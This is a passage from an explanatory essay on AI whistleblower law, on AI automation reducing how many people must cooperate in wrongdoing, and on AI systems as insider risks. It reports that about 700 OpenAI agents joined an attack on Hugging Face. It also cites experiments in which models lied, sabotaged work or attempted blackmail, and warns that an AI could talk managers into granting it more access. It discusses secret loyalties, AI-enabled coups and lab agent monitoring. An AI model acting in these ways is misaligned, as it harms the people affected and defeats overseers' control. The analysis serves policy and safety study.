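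The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked some of these questions on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and they asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. But they had already called the three "apparent whistleblowers", and a company can decline to answer a letter. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Committees can issue subpoenas, but a court would be better placed to examine trade secrets in private and decide an individual case.

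### What the law protects

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, gives some legal protection to whistleblowers at developers of the most powerful AI models, depending on their job and whom they tell. Its main whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover contractors, or engineers in other roles who notice a danger.

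California's SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues note that such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person each month on the report.

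In court, the employee must first show that reporting the danger contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. To do that, a company would have to show a judge evidence that it had kept from the public.

SB 53 may give the three OpenAI researchers little protection. Their warnings to managers could qualify if they reasonably believed that the new designs created a catastrophic risk, but the law does not protect reports to Greenblatt, METR or journalists. The Google employees who opposed the Pentagon deal would have even less protection, because they objected to a contract for lawful uses. A more general California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but it does not help if the danger is legal.

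The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

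Under this bill, an employee who had warned the government about OpenAI's testing before the attack on Hugging Face would have a clearer claim than under current federal law, which protects private-sector workers mostly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues campaign for stronger protection and support the bill, though they think it has gaps.

The bill was still pending in early November 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If the protections do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce them.

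The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From August 2026, this protection was due to cover reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. People can report inside the company or to an authority, and may go public if the authority fails to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If a whistleblower then loses their job, the employer has to prove it had a legitimate reason. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so engineers in San Francisco cannot normally rely on it.

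Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which is also outside the EU. British law protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a danger to health or safety in the public interest, even if the danger breaks no law. Workers who tell a journalist find it harder to qualify for protection than those who tell their employer or a regulator.

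## What happens to the safeguard when AI does the specialists' work

Whistleblower laws protect employees who object to a wrongful project, but they don't help if the project needs so few employees that none objects. AI could bring this about by doing work that used to take large teams. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the most extreme version of the danger, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country.

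### Why taking power has needed many people

Anyone who tries to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and technicians to keep communications running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

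Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could deploy AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that other people use. Or a small group could have sole access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or weapons design. All three could begin inside an AI lab, because labs train the models and use them before anyone else.

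The argument depends on abilities that AI systems do not yet have. Using armed force still mostly requires human soldiers, and a leader who no longer needed them would still face courts, voters and other countries. But lesser kinds of misuse require much less automation. A chief executive who wanted to hide a failed safety test, or adapt a model for a customer the company should not serve, would only have to replace some engineers with AI.

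In the earlier example, 100 people took part in wrongdoing and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, which gave an 87% chance of at least one report. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only five people, that chance falls to 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. Each of the five would need a 33% chance of reporting to bring it back to 87%.

A leader who needs only a few people can also pick the most loyal. The last column of this table assumes that doing so cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.5%.

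| People needed | Chance of a report at 2% each | Chance of a report at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% |

Refusals also become less effective as AI reduces the number of specialists a project needs. If 50 people are qualified and a project needs 20 of them, 31 refusals would stop it. If the project needs only five, it would take 46.

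Smaller teams make theft less likely. If each person with access has a 0.1% yearly chance of betraying the lab, cutting the team from 100 people to five lowers the yearly chance of at least one betrayal from 9.5% to 0.5%. But Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models greatly increase the damage a malicious insider can do. A smaller team also means fewer witnesses to anything the leadership does.

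Labs could replace some of the lost witnesses with outsiders. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations. If two evaluators joined the project of five, and each had a 50% chance of noticing and reporting the wrongdoing, the chance of at least one report would rise from 10% to 77%. Evaluators are more likely than employees to report because reporting is their job, but they can only report on projects they know about.

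### How much of the labs' work AI already does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its product is useful. In June it said Claude wrote 80% of its code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Its listing documents gave a figure of more than 90% of contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company did not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code was used without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its operating figures.

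Engineers could be doing at least as much as before even if Claude writes most of the code. The filing also reports that the code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote 90% of that and the two figures use the same units, the other 10% could still be about 4.5 times an engineer's whole output in 2024.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring how far AI replaces researchers. It rates research and development tasks on a six-level scale designed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At the level called "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level up, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work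 was at or above the "collaborates" level, and none was at the top level, which has no human involvement.

Humans therefore still closely directed at least 64% of the work. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and used its own models to make the ratings. Another reader might draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads" elsewhere. Still, borderline cases alone can't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

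Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes Anthropic's study of its own workforce, in which AI agents' working hours passed employees' in March. By August, the agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in research. An hour of an agent's work may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so these ratios do not show that one researcher with agents could replace 20.

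Automation hasn't shrunk the company either. Its staff grew more than fivefold while Claude took over the coding. But the mix of people has changed. About a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI, and the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Most signers of Szilard's 1945 petition were junior. Senior staff are harder to replace and may understand more of a project, but they often have more money at stake and closer ties to the leadership.

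People who supervise agents see less of the work than people who do it themselves. By June, a shortage of human code reviewers had become the main limit on Anthropic's output, The Next Web reports, and the company now uses Claude to review code as well as write it. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before an agent takes it, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to humans. The monitoring may be good at catching an agent that misbehaves, but carrying out a manager's improper instruction might not look like misbehavior.

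The best outside check so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. It found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, with signs that work done entirely by AI might soon matter more. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

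In informal Slack polls, a few employees gave much higher estimates, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR (2026) had warned about such answers in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey behind it was weak evidence because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

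Nobody outside the labs regularly publishes figures on how much of their research AI does. METR's assessment covers one company at one time, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. According to Globaia, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. The public has only the company's own estimate that safety received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in one sample week in July. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that the existing data, mostly tests of what models can do, may not reflect how far labs have automated their work. They propose measures that companies and outside organisations could track, such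 as the share of research spending that goes on equipment rather than people.

### Whether AI replaces specialists for outsiders

Outsiders have also needed skilled people. If an AI model could supply the tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme seems to have lacked, a similar group would not have to recruit a specialist who might refuse or go to the police.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks. In the summer of 2025 they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use AI models. Participants then attempted tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

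The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped a little or not at all.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the AI group's true completion rate had been at least about 22%, more than three times that of the other group. A modest benefit could still matter if thousands of people tried. We can also learn little from the trial about someone who already has laboratory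 training, or about a group with years to practise.

Newer models are considerably more capable, and nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with any model from 2026. In the nearest test that Delaney and colleagues cite, Anthropic compared people who used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview with people who used an earlier model or no AI. But the participants worked on protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. Writing a good protocol is a different skill from carrying it out, as nuclear weapons designers found with their own textbooks.

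An AI lab's leaders may be able to do without specialists sooner than a terrorist group can, because lab staff do most of their work on computers, where AI is strongest. Cyberattacks by outsiders are an exception, because they also require little or no physical work.

### Whether AI systems would refuse

One reply to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is that AI systems could refuse in place of the people they replace. Anthropic has adopted this idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and is used in training them. Anthropic writes that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution's short list of things Claude should never do, whatever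 arguments it hears, includes helping anyone take extreme and illegitimate control of society.

Anthropic leaves less obvious cases to Claude's judgement and asks it to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means such as winning an election, whether courts or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly.

In its Model Spec, the equivalent document, OpenAI puts less emphasis than Anthropic on models refusing in place of the people they replace. The late 2025 version still rules out using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction, or to erode people's participation in civic life. These rules take priority over customers' instructions and would cover much of what a would-be dictator might ask for.

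Neither company wants its models to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic accepts that doing so might in principle be right in severe cases, but tells Claude to rule it out for now because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could do great harm. A model often cannot check what a user tells it, and someone may be trying to deceive it. OpenAI lists whistleblowing among the goals its models should not pursue unprompted. A model that follows these rules would behave like the students in Amsterdam who refused without reporting.

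Refusals by AI systems also differ from human ones because thousands of agents may be copies of one model. If 100 people each have a 2% chance of objecting and decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is about 87%. If 100 copies of a model all respond alike and the model has a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of any objection is still 2%. The same similarity would make a reliable model very hard to get around, since no copy would be willing to help. Real agents fall somewhere between full independence and identical behavior. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July, and the other 500 or so did not prevent it.

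A more basic problem is that whoever trains a model can change what it refuses. Labs already make helpful-only versions for safety research, and Anthropic's constitution covers only its main, generally available models, so a specialised model may follow other rules. An employer can dismiss a person who refuses, but cannot change that person's values overnight and put them back to work.

Anthropic does not want Claude to prevent such changes, and its constitution asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. If Claude had strong evidence that someone had stolen its weights or was training it without authority, it should stop helping, but not deceive anyone, sabotage the work or resist retraining. Anthropic's reason is that training might accidentally give a model bad values, which people would then need to be able to fix. A model that could not be retrained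 would be harder for a corrupt leader to misuse, but much more dangerous if its own judgement were wrong.

The models' refusals therefore protect best against customers and ordinary employees, who cannot retrain them. They protect against a lab's leaders only if other people must agree before anyone changes the model or uses a less restricted version. Suppose secretly retraining a model takes ten specialists, carrying out the project takes five others, and each of the fifteen has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 26%, compared with 10% if the leaders need only the five. Specialists' consciences still matter in this case, especially those of the small group who control training.

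Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that labs forbid their models to help with coups, apply the rule to models used internally, and have auditors look for secret loyalties. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself. Such rules would be easier to enforce if outsiders could confirm which model a lab was running.

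### AI systems as a new kind of insider

An AI agent with access to a lab's code and computers is in much the same position as an employee with that access. Martin and Mercer suggest that their definition of an insider works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to the US government, which now runs AI models on classified networks. They found that most official rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover AI systems.

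Pistillo and colleagues overstate the case when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They cite experiments in which models lied, sabotaged work or tried to blackmail someone, but they acknowledge that a model may not behave that way outside a test designed to provoke it. The evidence about human spies comes from real cases. There are few confirmed cases of AI systems causing serious harm from inside an organisation, although Martin and Mercer add that few people have been looking for them.

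Some of the practices that organisations use with people transfer to AI systems much better than others.

| Practice with people | Nearest equivalent for AI systems |
|---|---|
| Checks on identity, debts and criminal record | No direct equivalent; the developer's documentation, the training data and any past incidents give some clues |
| Psychological assessment | Automated tests of honesty and other behaviour, with results that are hard to interpret |
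| Access according to role | The same, with regular checks that a system has not gained more access than it needs |
| Continuous vetting | Repeated testing and constant monitoring |
| Reports from colleagues | Models from different developers checking each other's work |
| Suspension of a clearance | Immediate withdrawal of access |
| Fear of punishment | No clear equivalent |

Graded access is the easiest measure to apply to AI agents, because an organisation can limit what an agent can reach without knowing anything about its motives. But access tends to grow. Employees often keep old permissions when they change jobs, and Martin and Mercer warn that an AI system could persuade a manager that it needs more access to do its work.

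Continuous evaluation should in some ways be easier with AI. A lab can run thousands of tests on a model, whereas constant interviews would tire and offend an employee. But a result may be out of date as soon as the developer updates the model. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will be used, monitoring it throughout its use and deciding in advance which behaviour would end its access.

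Vetting before hiring is the safeguard that transfers least well from people to AI systems. Background investigators look for debts or foreign contacts because people who had them have sometimes betrayed their employers. Researchers have no comparable history for AI systems. They do not yet agree whether a model has a stable personality, let alone which traits predict harm.

AI can also help an organisation find human insiders. OpenAI says its own models helped trace the recorder in its conference room to an employee in October 2026. Martin and Mercer expect AI to be useful for summarising access logs, spotting unusual behaviour and analysing the large amounts of data involved in vetting.

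Cheaper monitoring would still flag mostly loyal people, because spies are rare. It could also help a lab's leaders identify a whistleblower, although they would hardly need monitoring for that if only five people knew about the project.
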